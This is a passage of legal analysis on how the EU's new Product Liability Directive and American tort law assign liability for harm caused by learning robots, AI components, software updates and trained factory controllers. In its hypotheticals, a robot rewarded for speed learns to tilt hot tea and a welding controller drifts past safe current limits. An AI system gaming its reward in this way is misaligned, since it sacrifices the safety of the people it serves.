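The directive's coverage of psychological harm matters most for chatbots and other products that have no physical contact with people. Recital 21 limits that coverage to medically certified damage that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment, so distress alone does not qualify.

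Recital 24 excludes discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss, which is money lost without an injury or damage to property, as grounds for liability on their own. Many failures of trained models cause only these harms, such as when a hiring model rejects women or a medical program leaks patients' records. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent physically harms someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. The customer may still have a claim under a contract or another law.

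### The defect test

A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. The expectations that count are those of the public at large, not those of the injured person. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including nine listed in Article 7.

One factor is how the maker presents the product, including its labels, instructions and technical features. A maker that advertises its car as safe around any pedestrian raises what people may expect. Warnings do much less to lower those expectations. Under Recital 31, information supplied with an otherwise defective product cannot make it safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. In the plywood crash, a notice to passengers about half-hidden pedestrians would therefore not defeat the injured man's claim. The directive thus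 avoids an odd result of Geistfeld's proposal, under which a warning the man never saw might count against him.

Courts also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The recital mentions lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. A driver who looks away while a driver-assistance system steers seems a likely example. The intended users matter as well, so people may expect more caution from a robot built for patients with dementia. The foreseeable effect of other products counts too. If a smart stove wrongly signals to the robot that a hotplate is off, the robot's maker may be liable for the robot's reliance on that signal.

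To decide whether a product is defective, courts also consider safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, and any recall. A recall is evidence of a defect but does not by itself create a presumption of one. Courts also consider when the product went on the market or, if the maker kept control of it after that, when that control ended.

For products "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as smoke alarms, a separate provision requires the court to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This resembles Geistfeld's perfection tax, in which each failure of a safety measure would make its developer liable. The Directive is milder, because the failure is one circumstance among several and the court still asks what safety people may expect. The provision also covers fewer products. It applies to a stand-alone collision alarm but not to a driverless car, whose purpose is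 to transport people. A braking guard inside the car might be covered, depending on whether the court looks at the component or the whole vehicle.

### Products that keep learning

The ninth circumstance is the effect on the product of any ability to keep learning, or to acquire new features, after it goes on sale. This covers changes that make a product safer as well as those that make it less safe, so the maker of a robot that learns to keep away from its owner's dog can rely on that improvement.

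Suppose instead that the robot adjusts its parameters according to the family's reactions, and they praise it for bringing tea quickly. It walked at 0.4 metres per second with a full cup when they bought it. After six months, it takes corners at 0.9 metres per second and scalds a child. A robot of the same model in a more patient household still walks at 0.4 metres per second.

The maker will argue that the robot was safe when sold and became dangerous because of how the family trained it. Article 7 weakens that argument, because the maker sold the robot with the ability to change. A court can ask what the maker allowed the robot to learn. For example, the maker could have written a rule that capped the robot's speed at 0.5 metres per second whenever it carried hot liquid. If the maker left out that rule, the slow robot next door lacks it too, and both robots may be defective even though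 only one has hurt anybody.

According to Recital 32, the reason for this provision is that people may legitimately expect manufacturers to design software and its algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour to develop therefore "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

Lawyers can read that sentence in two ways. Taken literally, it makes the manufacturer liable whenever behaviour that developed unexpectedly hurts someone, with no separate inquiry into whether the robot was defective. This would come close to the strict liability that many American scholars want for AI. On a narrower reading, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by saying the behaviour was unexpected, but the claimant still has to show that the robot lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect.

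The articles support the narrower reading. Article 10 requires the claimant to prove a defect, and a recital could hardly abolish a requirement in an article. Article 7 treats learning as one circumstance among others. The word "remain" also suggests that the manufacturer was already liable on some other ground.

The two readings would lead to different results if the maker had taken every sensible precaution. Suppose the robot has the speed cap but learns to save time by tilting the cup in a way that no test revealed. The maker is liable for the burn under the literal reading, but under the narrower one it can argue that the public is not entitled to expect a robot that never spills. This would be hard to argue, since most people expect a household robot not to scald children. The maker might also try the separate defence for defects that nobody could have discovered.

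The recital fits frozen models less well. The planner in the plywood crash surprised its makers, but it already had its blind spot on the day of sale. The injured man could argue that the planner "developed" the behaviour in training, but the article that the recital explains concerns learning after the sale. He does not need this argument, because the list in Article 7 is not exhaustive and people can expect makers to prevent hazardous behaviour in frozen software too.

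### What the single test leaves to judges

Much of the American dispute over the plywood crash would not arise under the Directive. It doesn't treat manufacturing and design defects as separate categories, so nobody has to identify the "intended design" of a planner. The court asks whether the car was as safe as people are entitled to expect, regardless of whether the maker left out a batch of recordings, chose a poor training objective or installed a corrupted file. The man also doesn't have to propose a reasonable alternative design.

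Earlier cases may help a claimant. Under Recital 30, a court can find a product defective without establishing its actual defectiveness if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This suits models that don't change after release, but makers will almost certainly dispute what counts as a series, since two cars might run the same release but have different cameras.

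Judges still have to decide what the public may expect of a driverless car. The maker in the earlier fleet example can argue that people are entitled only to cars that drive better than humans, and that its cars do. The man can answer that an attentive driver would have noticed him. Article 7 doesn't specify whether the court should judge the cars by their average performance or by the single crash, and it doesn't mention the cost of precautions.

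Claimants could therefore still use alternative designs as evidence. If a cheap braking guard would prevent a fifth of the fleet's pedestrian injuries, a judge may well conclude that people can expect the guard. But under the Directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one, including an update, exists or comes later. If the maker's retrained release stops for the man with the plywood in a replay of the sensor data, that alone does not prove a defect in the release in use when he was hit, though he can still use the replay alongside other evidence.

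Member states must publish final judgments of their appeal and supreme courts in these cases, and the European Commission will collect them in a public database. Common answers may emerge from these judgments, though probably not for years.

### Which companies are liable

A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents it under their own name or brand. A supermarket that puts its logo on a robot from an unknown factory is therefore a manufacturer. So is a company that builds a product for its own use, such as one that builds driverless taxis and puts them into service without selling them.

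The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its use. Components can be intangible, and they include related services, which are digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. Article 8 covers the providers of these services through the definition of a component, without naming them separately. Internet access does not count as a related service, but a robot that becomes dangerous whenever it loses its connection could itself be defective.

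Companies that supply training data are probably not liable under the directive. Their recordings shape the model's parameters but do not go into the robot, and the directive does not treat information as a product. The claimant would have to sue the company that trained the model on the recordings.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product may be liable. A distributor, such as a shop, is liable only if the injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same applies to an online marketplace that leads an average customer to believe it is the supplier.

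Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. If they do not, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes a hazard or increases the risk.

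A dealer who retrains used household robots to chop vegetables in restaurants, and then resells them, would probably meet both conditions. If a battery catches fire, the dealer can avoid liability by proving that the defect concerns a part that the retraining did not affect. If a robot cuts a cook, this is much harder to prove than for a dealer who had changed one written rule and could show that the rest of the program was unchanged.

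### One burn and three companies

The kettle accident could involve several companies. Suppose an American company trains a general model for controlling robot arms. A Danish firm with twelve employees fine-tunes it (trains it further) on kitchen tasks. A Korean manufacturer installs the result in its robots, and a Dutch importer brings them into the EU.

The American recordings show few people reaching across a worktop, so the model predicts arm movements badly. The Danish firm rewarded speed, which made the model less likely to pause when someone comes close. The Korean manufacturer put the camera where a kettle blocks its view.

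The Korean manufacturer is liable for the whole robot, including any defective components built into it, so the neighbour can show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, without showing which company caused the defect. This helps her more with learned behaviour than it would with programmed behaviour. If each company had written its own code, an expert might find the faulty module, but fine-tuning often changes the supplier's parameters directly, so the work of both firms ends up in the same set of numbers.

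She can also claim from the Danish firm, because it developed the tuned model. A component maker has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A written order from the Korean company to minimise delivery times would help the Danish firm prove this, but a general request for a responsive robot probably would not.

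The American supplier can contest liability more easily. The neighbour would have to show that the original model was defective and that it made the robot defective. The supplier can reply that its model paused near people before the fine-tuning. Engineers could check this by running the recorded sensor data through both versions. If the original pauses and the tuned version does not, the fine-tuning seems to have removed the pause. If both misjudge where the neighbour's arm is going, the supplier may still be liable.

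The supplier's licence could also affect its liability. Under the Directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product if it authorises or consents to a modification. A supplier that expressly allows customers to fine-tune its model may therefore keep control of the tuned version, and would then lose some defences about when the defect arose. Under Recital 18, however, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. A standard licence that permits modification goes further than that, but courts have yet to decide whether it counts as authorisation or consent.

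### Sharing the bill

Suppose the neighbour's losses come to €80,000 and all three companies are liable. Their liability is joint and several, so she can claim the full sum from any one of them. She can also claim it from the Dutch importer, which may be the easiest to sue.

Whoever pays the neighbour can then seek contributions from the others under national law. Suppose the Korean manufacturer pays her €80,000, and a court assigns 50 percent of the responsibility to the Danish firm, 30 percent to the American supplier and 20 percent to the manufacturer. The manufacturer recovers €40,000 from the Danish firm and €24,000 from the supplier, and bears the remaining €16,000. If the Danish firm is bankrupt, the other companies have to absorb its €40,000, but the neighbour keeps her full compensation.

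The percentages would be hard to justify. In this example, the robot would have avoided the burn if it had either paused or predicted her movement correctly, so no calculation from the sensor log can produce a split of 50 and 30. Companies have good reason to settle the shares by contract beforehand. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, advises them to review their supplier agreements for this purpose.

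A manufacturer may agree by contract not to seek recourse from a software company that was a small enterprise when it placed its software on the market. If the Danish firm met that condition and the Korean manufacturer had agreed to this, the manufacturer would bear €56,000 of the €80,000. The neighbour could still demand the full amount from the Danish firm, because no contract can limit what a company owes an injured person. National law cannot cap that amount either.

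Her own carelessness can reduce her compensation. If she ignored the robot's spoken warning and reached across its path, a court might take off a quarter and award €60,000, or in an extreme case award nothing. The example in Recital 55 is an injured person who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. Other people's mistakes do not reduce her compensation unless she is responsible for those people. If the robot's owner had overfilled the kettle, the companies liable for the defective robot would still owe her the full amount.

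### The starting date and the state of national law

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the old directive continues to apply only to products from before 9 December, so a robot first supplied on that day would have come under neither. An official correction (corrigendum) closed this gap on 7 May 2026.

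Older products stay under the old rules even if they injure someone years later. The date that counts is when the product was first supplied on the EU market in the course of business, which can be a delivery to a wholesaler. A robot that reached a Dutch wholesaler in November remains an old product even if a family buys it in January. An identical robot that the importer first supplied in mid-December appears to be a new one, because the definition seems to apply to each unit separately. Two people injured in the same way by robots running the same frozen model could therefore have different rights. The line between old and new is less clear for software that a company supplies continuously from a server. An old product can come under the new rules if a software update or later learning substantially modifies it.

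The deadline for national laws is 9 December 2026, and many states were far behind in the autumn. By September, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve states had prepared drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany then became at least the fourth to finish. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Slovakia and the Netherlands had also been close to adoption. On 4 December, Austria still had no government bill before parliament, although a ministry draft had been through consultation. Northern Ireland must implement the Directive by the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

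The delay matters to injured people because the Directive does not apply directly in member states, as Covington (2025), another law firm, explains. Under settled EU case law, someone injured by a new robot in a country without a new statute cannot enforce the Directive against the manufacturer. The national court must interpret its existing law in line with the Directive as far as it can. The court may then be able to treat software as a product, but it is unlikely to be able to remove a deductible if the old statute specifies the amount.

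National versions will also differ somewhat. Denmark plans to keep a rule that once a claimant has proved a defect and the harm it caused, a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for some presumptions that help claimants. It is doubtful that the Directive permits this. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, expect such differences between national laws to influence where claimants sue. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group in Brussels, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

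## Behaviour that changes after the product is sold

Product liability law has traditionally judged a product by its condition when it left the maker. This suits a frozen model, which is still the same when an accident happens. It works less well when the maker later replaces the model's parameters, or when the product keeps adjusting them in the buyer's home.

### The older rule

The European Union's *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) still governs older products. Under the directive, as reprinted by LawPlayer, a producer avoids liability by proving it "probable that the defect which caused the damage did not exist" when the producer put the product into circulation.

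Under the old directive, a maker was not liable if it showed that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. That is fair to the maker of a ladder that a later owner has sawn short, but taken literally, the rule also frees a maker whose own later work caused the harm. Suppose a home robot is sold with a policy that makes it wait at the top of the stairs while anyone is coming up. Two years later, the maker releases a retrained version that folds laundry better but no longer waits, and the robot knocks a visitor down the stairs. Engineers replay the sensor data through the original version, and it waits, which shows that the defect did not exist when the maker supplied the robot. The visitor could argue that the update was a separate product with its own supply date, but lawyers disagreed about whether the directive covered software at all.

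Continual learning causes the same difficulty without an update. If the robot stops waiting because its owner praises quick deliveries, the parameters that left the factory were harmless. The visitor has a better reply here, which is that the robot was defective from the beginning because it could unlearn its caution.

### Control after the sale

The European Union's new Directive deals with later changes through the concept of "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4, a manufacturer controls a change, such as an update or a new component, if it makes the change or consents to someone else making it. It also keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, whether or not it does. A company that can send software to its robots over the internet may therefore control them for many years.

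It is hard to say when a maker's control over a product it has sold ends. A maker that announces the end of support but keeps its update servers running can arguably still supply updates. It would have a stronger case that its control had ended if it had shut the servers down.

A maker that still controls a product after selling it cannot insist that a court judge the product only as it was on the day of sale, because the court also considers the moment when the product left the maker's control. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, calls control the crucial factor because a maker that has it can correct what the product has learned. He also reports another scholar's view that the later date should apply only to software. That makes sense for a robot, since its maker can change its parameters remotely but not its arm. However, the Bundesregierung's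 *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill behind Germany's new law, applies the later date to the whole product.

### When a maker can say that the defect came later

The Directive keeps the old defence but removes it where makers of software would most want to use it. The steps are as follows.

1. The injured person shows that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.
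2. The maker may then prove that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market.
3. This proof does not help if the defect is due to software, an update, a connected digital service, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, provided that the cause was within the maker's control.

In the stairs example, the replay shows that the update removed the waiting. Under the old rule this would have freed the maker from liability, but it now helps the visitor because the maker supplied the update. An importer cannot use the defence either if the cause was within the manufacturer's control. The defence still applies to other causes, such as a gripper that an independent repairer fits badly.

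The maker has a weak argument if it blames the owner's praise, rather than the software, for a defective habit the robot learned at home. The changed parameters are part of the software, and the maker supplied the algorithm that changed them. Recital 50 of the European Union's text expressly mentions machine-learning algorithms among the causes for which manufacturers remain liable.

The provision on missing updates matters most for frozen models, which can become less safe without changing. For example, a robot might recognise every common baby gate when it goes on sale in 2027, but walk into the transparent gates that become popular two years later. Its maker cannot defend itself by showing that the robot was safe in 2027 if an update was necessary to keep it safe and the maker was able to supply one. The Directive creates no duty to provide updates, but a maker may have to pay for harm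 that results from not providing them. Recital 51 mainly discusses security holes, but the article covers any update necessary for safety. If the maker supplied the update and the owner didn't install it, the maker can still use that defence.

### When learning makes a new product

The law treats a substantially modified product as new. Recital 40 includes modifications that result from an AI system's continuous learning, and dates them to when the change actually happens. Most generative models are frozen after training, while a much simpler controller can keep learning, so it is misleading to associate such learning with "generative" AI, as Izquierdo Grau does.

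Ampovska's *From user to manufacturer* compares how several EU laws define a substantial modification. Like the Directive's fallback definition, the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers many consumer goods, requires an unforeseen change that affects the danger the product poses. Unlike the Directive, it exempts changes that consumers make, or have someone else make, for their own use. The EU's AI Act exempts changes through continued learning in high-risk systems if the provider set them out in advance in its conformity assessment. The European Commission must issue guidelines on the AI Act's definition, but had not done so by July 2026.

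Gradual learning makes the date hard to find. The tea-carrying robot described earlier sped up from 0.4 to 0.9 metres per second over six months. Suppose its maker had assessed the risks of speeds up to 0.6, and the speed rose steadily over 180 days. The robot passed the limit after

180 × (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 72 days.

A court could reasonably choose day 72 because the robot began to move that day in a way the maker had not assessed, even though no single adjustment that day was large. Real learning is less steady than in this example, and if the robot saved no copies of its parameters, nobody may be able to work out the date.

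The Directive's definition of a substantial modification refers to whether the maker foresaw "that change". This wording suggests that the maker must have foreseen the specific change, and that writing "behaviour may change with use" in its risk assessment would not be enough. If the maker did foresee the faster walking, the change does not count as a substantial modification, but the maker then has to explain why it didn't cap the speed.

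Makers may also invoke the exception for consumers, arguing that the owner taught the robot. The better answer is probably that the owner merely used the robot, and the maker's software changed it. Otherwise Recital 40 would have little effect on consumer products, most of which learn from their owners.

Retraining a robot can change nearly every parameter yet barely affect its behaviour, or it can introduce an unintended danger. The legal tests for substantial modification depend on changes in performance and risk, not on how much of the file has changed, so a small but harmful update is more likely to qualify than a large harmless one. The German bill did not require the change in hazard or risk to be *significant*, although according to Ampovska the European Justice Forum wanted that requirement so that routine updates would not qualify.

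### Who becomes the manufacturer

The original maker remains the manufacturer if a substantial modification happens within its control. The rule that made the dealer with the retrained robots a manufacturer applies only to changes outside the original maker's control.

The definition of control fits this rule badly. A maker that can still send updates has control of the product, so the rule, read literally, would never cover anyone who modifies a connected robot, even a dealer that secretly replaced its model. The German bill avoids this result by making the test whether the modifier acted without the maker's consent.

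That test also gives a sensible result when users teach the product. A company that sells a robot designed to learn from its owner has consented to the results of ordinary teaching, so the owner does not become the manufacturer. The rule would not cover a private owner anyway, because it applies only to those who then supply the product or put it into service commercially. Professional users have less protection. Ampovska argues that a hospital that retrains a medical AI system may become its manufacturer, but that a doctor who only uses the system for an unapproved purpose has not altered it and is liable only for fault.

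### The ten-year limit

An injured person loses the right to compensation ten years after the product went on the market, unless she has already started proceedings. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge. She must also sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The three-year and ten-year periods existed under the old directive, as legalblog.ie's *Defective products* explains.

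A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but smaller updates do not. A maker could update a robot's model every month until nothing of the original policy remained, and the period would still run from the first sale if no single update counted as a substantial modification.

Izquierdo Grau finds a fixed time limit hard to reconcile with products that keep changing. He accepts, though, that ten years may be enough for technology that soon becomes obsolete, and that a limit makes insurance easier. The European Law Institute, a private body of legal experts, had proposed lifting the limit for harm caused by machine learning. Makers could then have relied on it only by proving that their products were defective from the start. Legislators did not adopt the proposal.

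The new period may also be too broad, because Article 17 restarts it for the whole product, not just the modified part. Read literally, the article would give the owner of a robot whose walk has changed ten more years to claim for a fire in its original battery. The original maker also lacks the defence that outside modifiers have for unaffected parts.

### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

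Under the development-risk defence, a maker also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what the maker knew. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control, which could be read as letting the maker choose the earlier date. But Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, and the German bill uses the moment when control ends. A research paper published in 2029 could therefore defeat the defence for a robot that went on sale in 2027, if the maker could still update the robot at that point.

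Suppose a robot learns to save time by tilting a cup of tea, as in the earlier example, and scalds a child. Nobody predicted this particular behaviour, but engineers have long known that trained models do unexpected things. Lerch's *All Agents Created Equal?*, which discusses an early proposal for the Directive, explains that such models only approximate the desired behaviour and that developers usually cannot test every possible input.

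Courts have dealt with a similar problem in simpler products. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the development-risks defence in a case about a burst mineral-water bottle. Bottlers knew that reused glass could have hidden cracks, even if they could not find the crack in this bottle. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court took the same approach to blood infected with hepatitis C. Once the danger was known, it did not matter that nobody could yet detect the infection in a particular bag.

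These decisions help the child, but perhaps not enough. Bottlers knew that bottles could burst, which is far more specific than knowing that trained models can behave unexpectedly. It is also generally known that new drugs can have unknown side effects. If such general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, the defence would be useless for whole industries. Legislators discussed machine learning in the recitals and kept the defence, so they would probably have said if they intended that result. The child's lawyers can reply by citing Recital 32, which concerns products designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

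A court could sensibly ask whether researchers already knew of this *kind* of failure. Systems that learn from rewards for speed are well known to sacrifice things the reward leaves out, such as keeping a cup upright. Under that test, the maker of the tea robot should lose. It would have a better argument if no researcher had yet described how such behaviour could arise.

The maker also cannot rely on rarity alone. If the habit develops in one household in 2,000, the chance that it appears in none of 10,000 independent simulated households is

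(1 − 1/2000)^10,000 ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7 percent. If engineers could have built a realistic simulation, they could almost certainly have discovered the habit, and the wording of the defence makes no allowance for the cost of looking. Whether simulated families would praise and scold a robot as real ones do is another matter, and the maker would probably concentrate on that.

Member states can keep their existing exclusions of the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and can add new ones for specific categories of products where the public interest justifies it. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products. Others excluded it only for some, such as food and medicines in Spain and products of the human body in France. Of these exclusions, only those in Finland and Luxembourg would help someone injured by a home robot, provided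 that the two countries keep them. The German bill retains the defence.

### One robot, with one fact changed at a time

In a hypothetical case, a German company puts a home robot with a frozen model on the market in March 2025. In June 2027 the company sends an update that lets the robot learn from its owner's reactions. The owner praises quick deliveries, and by October the robot no longer waits at the top of the stairs. In November it knocks down a visiting friend, who breaks her hip. A court finds the robot less safe than people are entitled to expect.

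The robot starts under the old rules, so the first question is whether the update brings it under the Directive. Product Law Perspective (2026), a law-firm blog, refers to a "substantial modification or update". An ordinary update should not qualify, but this one probably does, because the 2025 risk assessment covered a robot that did not learn, and learning added a danger. If so, the maker is liable under the Directive and cannot argue that the defect arose later, and the ten-year period ends in June 2037 instead of March 2035.

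This result is uncertain because the Directive's starting date refers to when a product was first supplied in the EU, and this product was first supplied in 2025. The friend therefore has to rely on the recitals that treat a modified product as new.

| Changed fact | Who is liable to the friend |
|---|---|
| The robot could learn from the start, the maker had assessed the risk of this habit, and the 2027 update only closes a security hole | Probably the maker, but under the old rules. It will say that the habit arose after the sale, and she will say that a robot able to learn it was already defective. |
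| The robot first goes on the market in January 2027 | The maker, under the Directive, whether or not the update is a substantial modification. |
| The maker shuts down its update servers in August 2027, before the habit develops | Probably the maker, because the robot could already learn the habit when control ended. |
| The owner ignores a later update that would have restored the waiting | The maker, for the full amount. The owner may also be liable for negligence. |
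| The owner installs a hobbyist's free model, which causes the fall | Probably nobody under the Directive. The maker can plead that the defect came later, from software outside its control. She may have a negligence claim against the owner. |
| A dealer replaces the model and resells the robot, and the new model causes the fall | The dealer, as manufacturer of the modified robot. |
| A hotel owns the robot, and its staff teach it the habit through the built-in learning | The maker, which consented to such learning. The hotel may be liable for negligence. |
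| The accident happens in 2036 | The maker, if the 2027 update was a substantial modification. Otherwise the ten-year period has ended. |

The case is more awkward if the owner pays a repair shop to replace the model and return the robot to him. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, work done on a consumer's behalf for his own use is not a substantial modification, so the shop would not become the manufacturer. The original maker could argue that the defect arose later. The friend would have to sue the shop for negligence, or sue the developer of the replacement model if the developer supplied it commercially. If the Directive's own definition applied instead, she could probably hold the shop strictly liable.

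### American law after the sale

American courts generally ask whether a product was defective when the maker sold or distributed it. The Third Restatement defines a defect by reference to that date, and section 402A covers products that reach the user "without substantial change". The friend would struggle to show a defect in the 2025 robot, because it didn't learn. Tesla's rolling stop raises the same difficulty, since any car sold before the release that introduced the function left the factory without it.

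The friend's claim would be stronger if she based it on the update. If the court treats software as a product, she can argue that the maker distributed a defective one in June 2027. If it does not, she can argue that the maker was careless in designing or testing the update. That claim requires more proof than strict liability, but it does not depend on the robot's condition in 2025.

The maker may argue that the owner altered the robot. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that the maker of a moulding machine was not liable after an employer cut a hole in its safety gate. That precedent fits a homeowner who disables a speed limit much better than one who uses a learning feature as the maker intended. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a maker may still be liable for failing to warn about the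 danger of an alteration.

Many states also recognise a duty to warn about dangers that the maker discovers after the sale. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, this duty arises if a reasonable seller would give a warning, which depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn and can assume that they are unaware of the risk.
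- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden.

A robot company can often message every owner's phone within minutes, whereas a maker of old factory machines might have no idea who owned them thirty years later. The robot company may also have records showing that its robots no longer wait on stairs. A duty to warn is therefore much easier to establish for connected products, although the claim is still one for negligence.

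A duty to warn does not oblige a seller to repair the product. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall or the seller has volunteered one, and the seller then fails to act with reasonable care. An American maker that knows about the problem with transparent baby gates may therefore satisfy tort law by warning parents. Under the Directive, a warning would not cure the defect, and even a careful maker could be liable for harm that an update it didn't supply would have prevented.

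Many American states set a final deadline for product claims, counted from the sale. States differ on whether a later change to the product restarts that period. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, a federal statute on small aircraft, sets a limit of 18 years. Replacing a part starts a new period, but only for claims that the new part caused the accident. A similar rule for software would let an injured person sue over a recent update without reviving old claims about other parts, such as the battery.

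## Defects made by learning systems on the production line

A car seat bracket is pressed and welded steel with no software in it. A trained model can still cause it to break by setting the wrong welding current or passing a bad weld at inspection. Unlike a home robot, the bracket doesn't learn after it is sold, so a bad weld was already there when it left the factory.

### A controller that drifts

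A spot welder clamps two steel sheets between copper electrodes and passes thousands of amperes through them until the metal melts and forms a small joint. Too little current makes the joint too small, while too much throws out molten metal and can leave a cavity inside. The weld lobe is the range of currents and times that give good welds.

The right weld setting shifts as the electrodes wear, so many factories use controllers that adjust it. According to Assembly Magazine, adaptive control automatically compensates for worn tips and records every weld and any change the controller makes. Some controllers follow written formulas, but a trained one can arrive at settings that no engineer wrote down. *Reinforcement Learning on Reconfigurable Hardware* (2025) describes an experiment on stainless steel in which a controller learned to start a laser weld with a spike of power, which overcame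 the surface's reflectivity, and then reduce the power. That setting was useful, but a controller with the same freedom can also learn a harmful one.

Suppose a bracket maker starts welding at 9.0 kiloamperes (kA) and retrains its controller every night. Its engineers limit each night's change to 0.1 kA but don't think to limit the total. A sensor begins to read low, so good welds look too small, and each new version of the controller uses a little more current. After twelve nights of changes too small to cause alarm, the current reaches 10.2 kA and stays there, though nobody approved that setting. Above 10.1 kA, some welds have cavities.

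Researchers know about this risk. *Learning and Adaptation in Wire Arc Additive Manufacturing Bead Geometry Control* (2026) concerns machines that build metal parts from layers of weld. The model learns from the layers already laid down, and each update minimises

‖ŷ_i − y_i‖² + λ‖θ − θ_i‖²

The first term is the error in predicting layer i. The second is a penalty that grows as the new parameters θ move away from θ_i, the parameters before the update, and a larger λ makes it stronger. If θ_i is reset at every update, many small changes can still add up to a large one. The penalty also restricts the parameters rather than the machine's settings. For the bracket maker, a written rule outside the model that caps the current at 10.1 kA would be simpler and safer.

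The same drift can affect an oven that cures glue or a machine that fills capsules. A controller rewarded for output might shorten the curing time by a second a week until the glue no longer hardens fully.

### An inspector that passes a bad part

Many factories use trained models to inspect products through cameras. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025) explains that early research assumed the training images covered every type of defect. In real factories, examples of defects are scarce and new types appear.

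The bracket maker's inspection model might have learned to recognise missing, undersized and burnt-through welds. A hidden cavity leaves only a faint splash on the surface, which resembles none of these, so the model may well pass the weld. The factory also cannot rely on the model to signal low confidence. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026), a study of printing faults on electric shavers, warns that a model trained on few samples may confidently give an unfamiliar defect a familiar label.

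Learned inspection systems also miss faults of known types. The system in *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) missed 6 of 96 defective samples, mainly because the heat damage was very subtle or the fault was near the edge. It also found real defects in several images that people had labelled good. Such a system may therefore be better than the people it replaces, but if a company installs the same frozen model on every line, every line will tend to miss the same kinds of fault.

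The two mechanisms are most dangerous together. If the inspector recognised cavities, a sudden rise in rejected brackets would reveal the controller's drift within a day or two.

### Few public cases

Published recalls or judgments that blame a trained model used in a factory are hard to find. One reason may be that learned control of machines is still new. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports on learned controllers that inserted and soldered cables on a working electric-motor line, but describes such methods as still mostly confined to laboratories. Another reason is that manufacturers' recall filings often describe factory software in a single phrase.

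The closest vehicle case is Tesla's recall of 14,575 Model Y cars in May 2026, some of which lacked the label stating their weight limits. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V315* (2026), an internal audit found one unlabelled car, and Tesla then found that the automated vision tool used to check for labels was "performing inconsistently". It estimated that 45 percent of the recalled cars, or about 6,600, had no label. The oldest dated from November 2024, so the problem may have gone unnoticed for 17 months. Tesla did not say whether the tool was a trained model, and it knew of no crash or injury linked to the missing labels.

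Subaru's 2018 recall of Ascent SUVs involved a defect that was programmed rather than learned. The cars might lack spot welds around the pillar between the front and rear doors, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 18V-508* (2018) gives the cause as improper programming of the welding robots. A routine sampling inspection caught the problem early. Consumer Reports' *2019 Subaru Ascent Recall* put the total at 293 cars, of which Subaru had sold nine.

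In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a trained model that a client in the medicines industry used to rate the risk of departures from procedure. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it didn't find words it had learned, such as "sterile", and rated every incident medium or low, although some should have been high. The quality team approved each rating because it looked plausible. Reviewers found the error only when they compared several months of ratings by site. Bhandari doesn't report any harm to patients.

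### Why liability is often simpler

Suppose a seat comes loose in a minor crash and injures a passenger. Her expert cuts open the broken bracket and finds a cavity where the maker's drawing requires solid metal. The bracket departs from its intended design, so it has a manufacturing defect. Under strict liability, it doesn't matter whether a tired welder, a wrong line of code or a retrained model caused it. She can prove the defect with the bracket and the drawing, without the model or its training data.

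Unlike the planner in the plywood crash, the bracket has a clear intended design, because its drawing specifies dimensions and strengths that an expert can measure. The maker gains nothing by proving that its controller makes fewer bad welds than people do, or that no better inspector was on the market.
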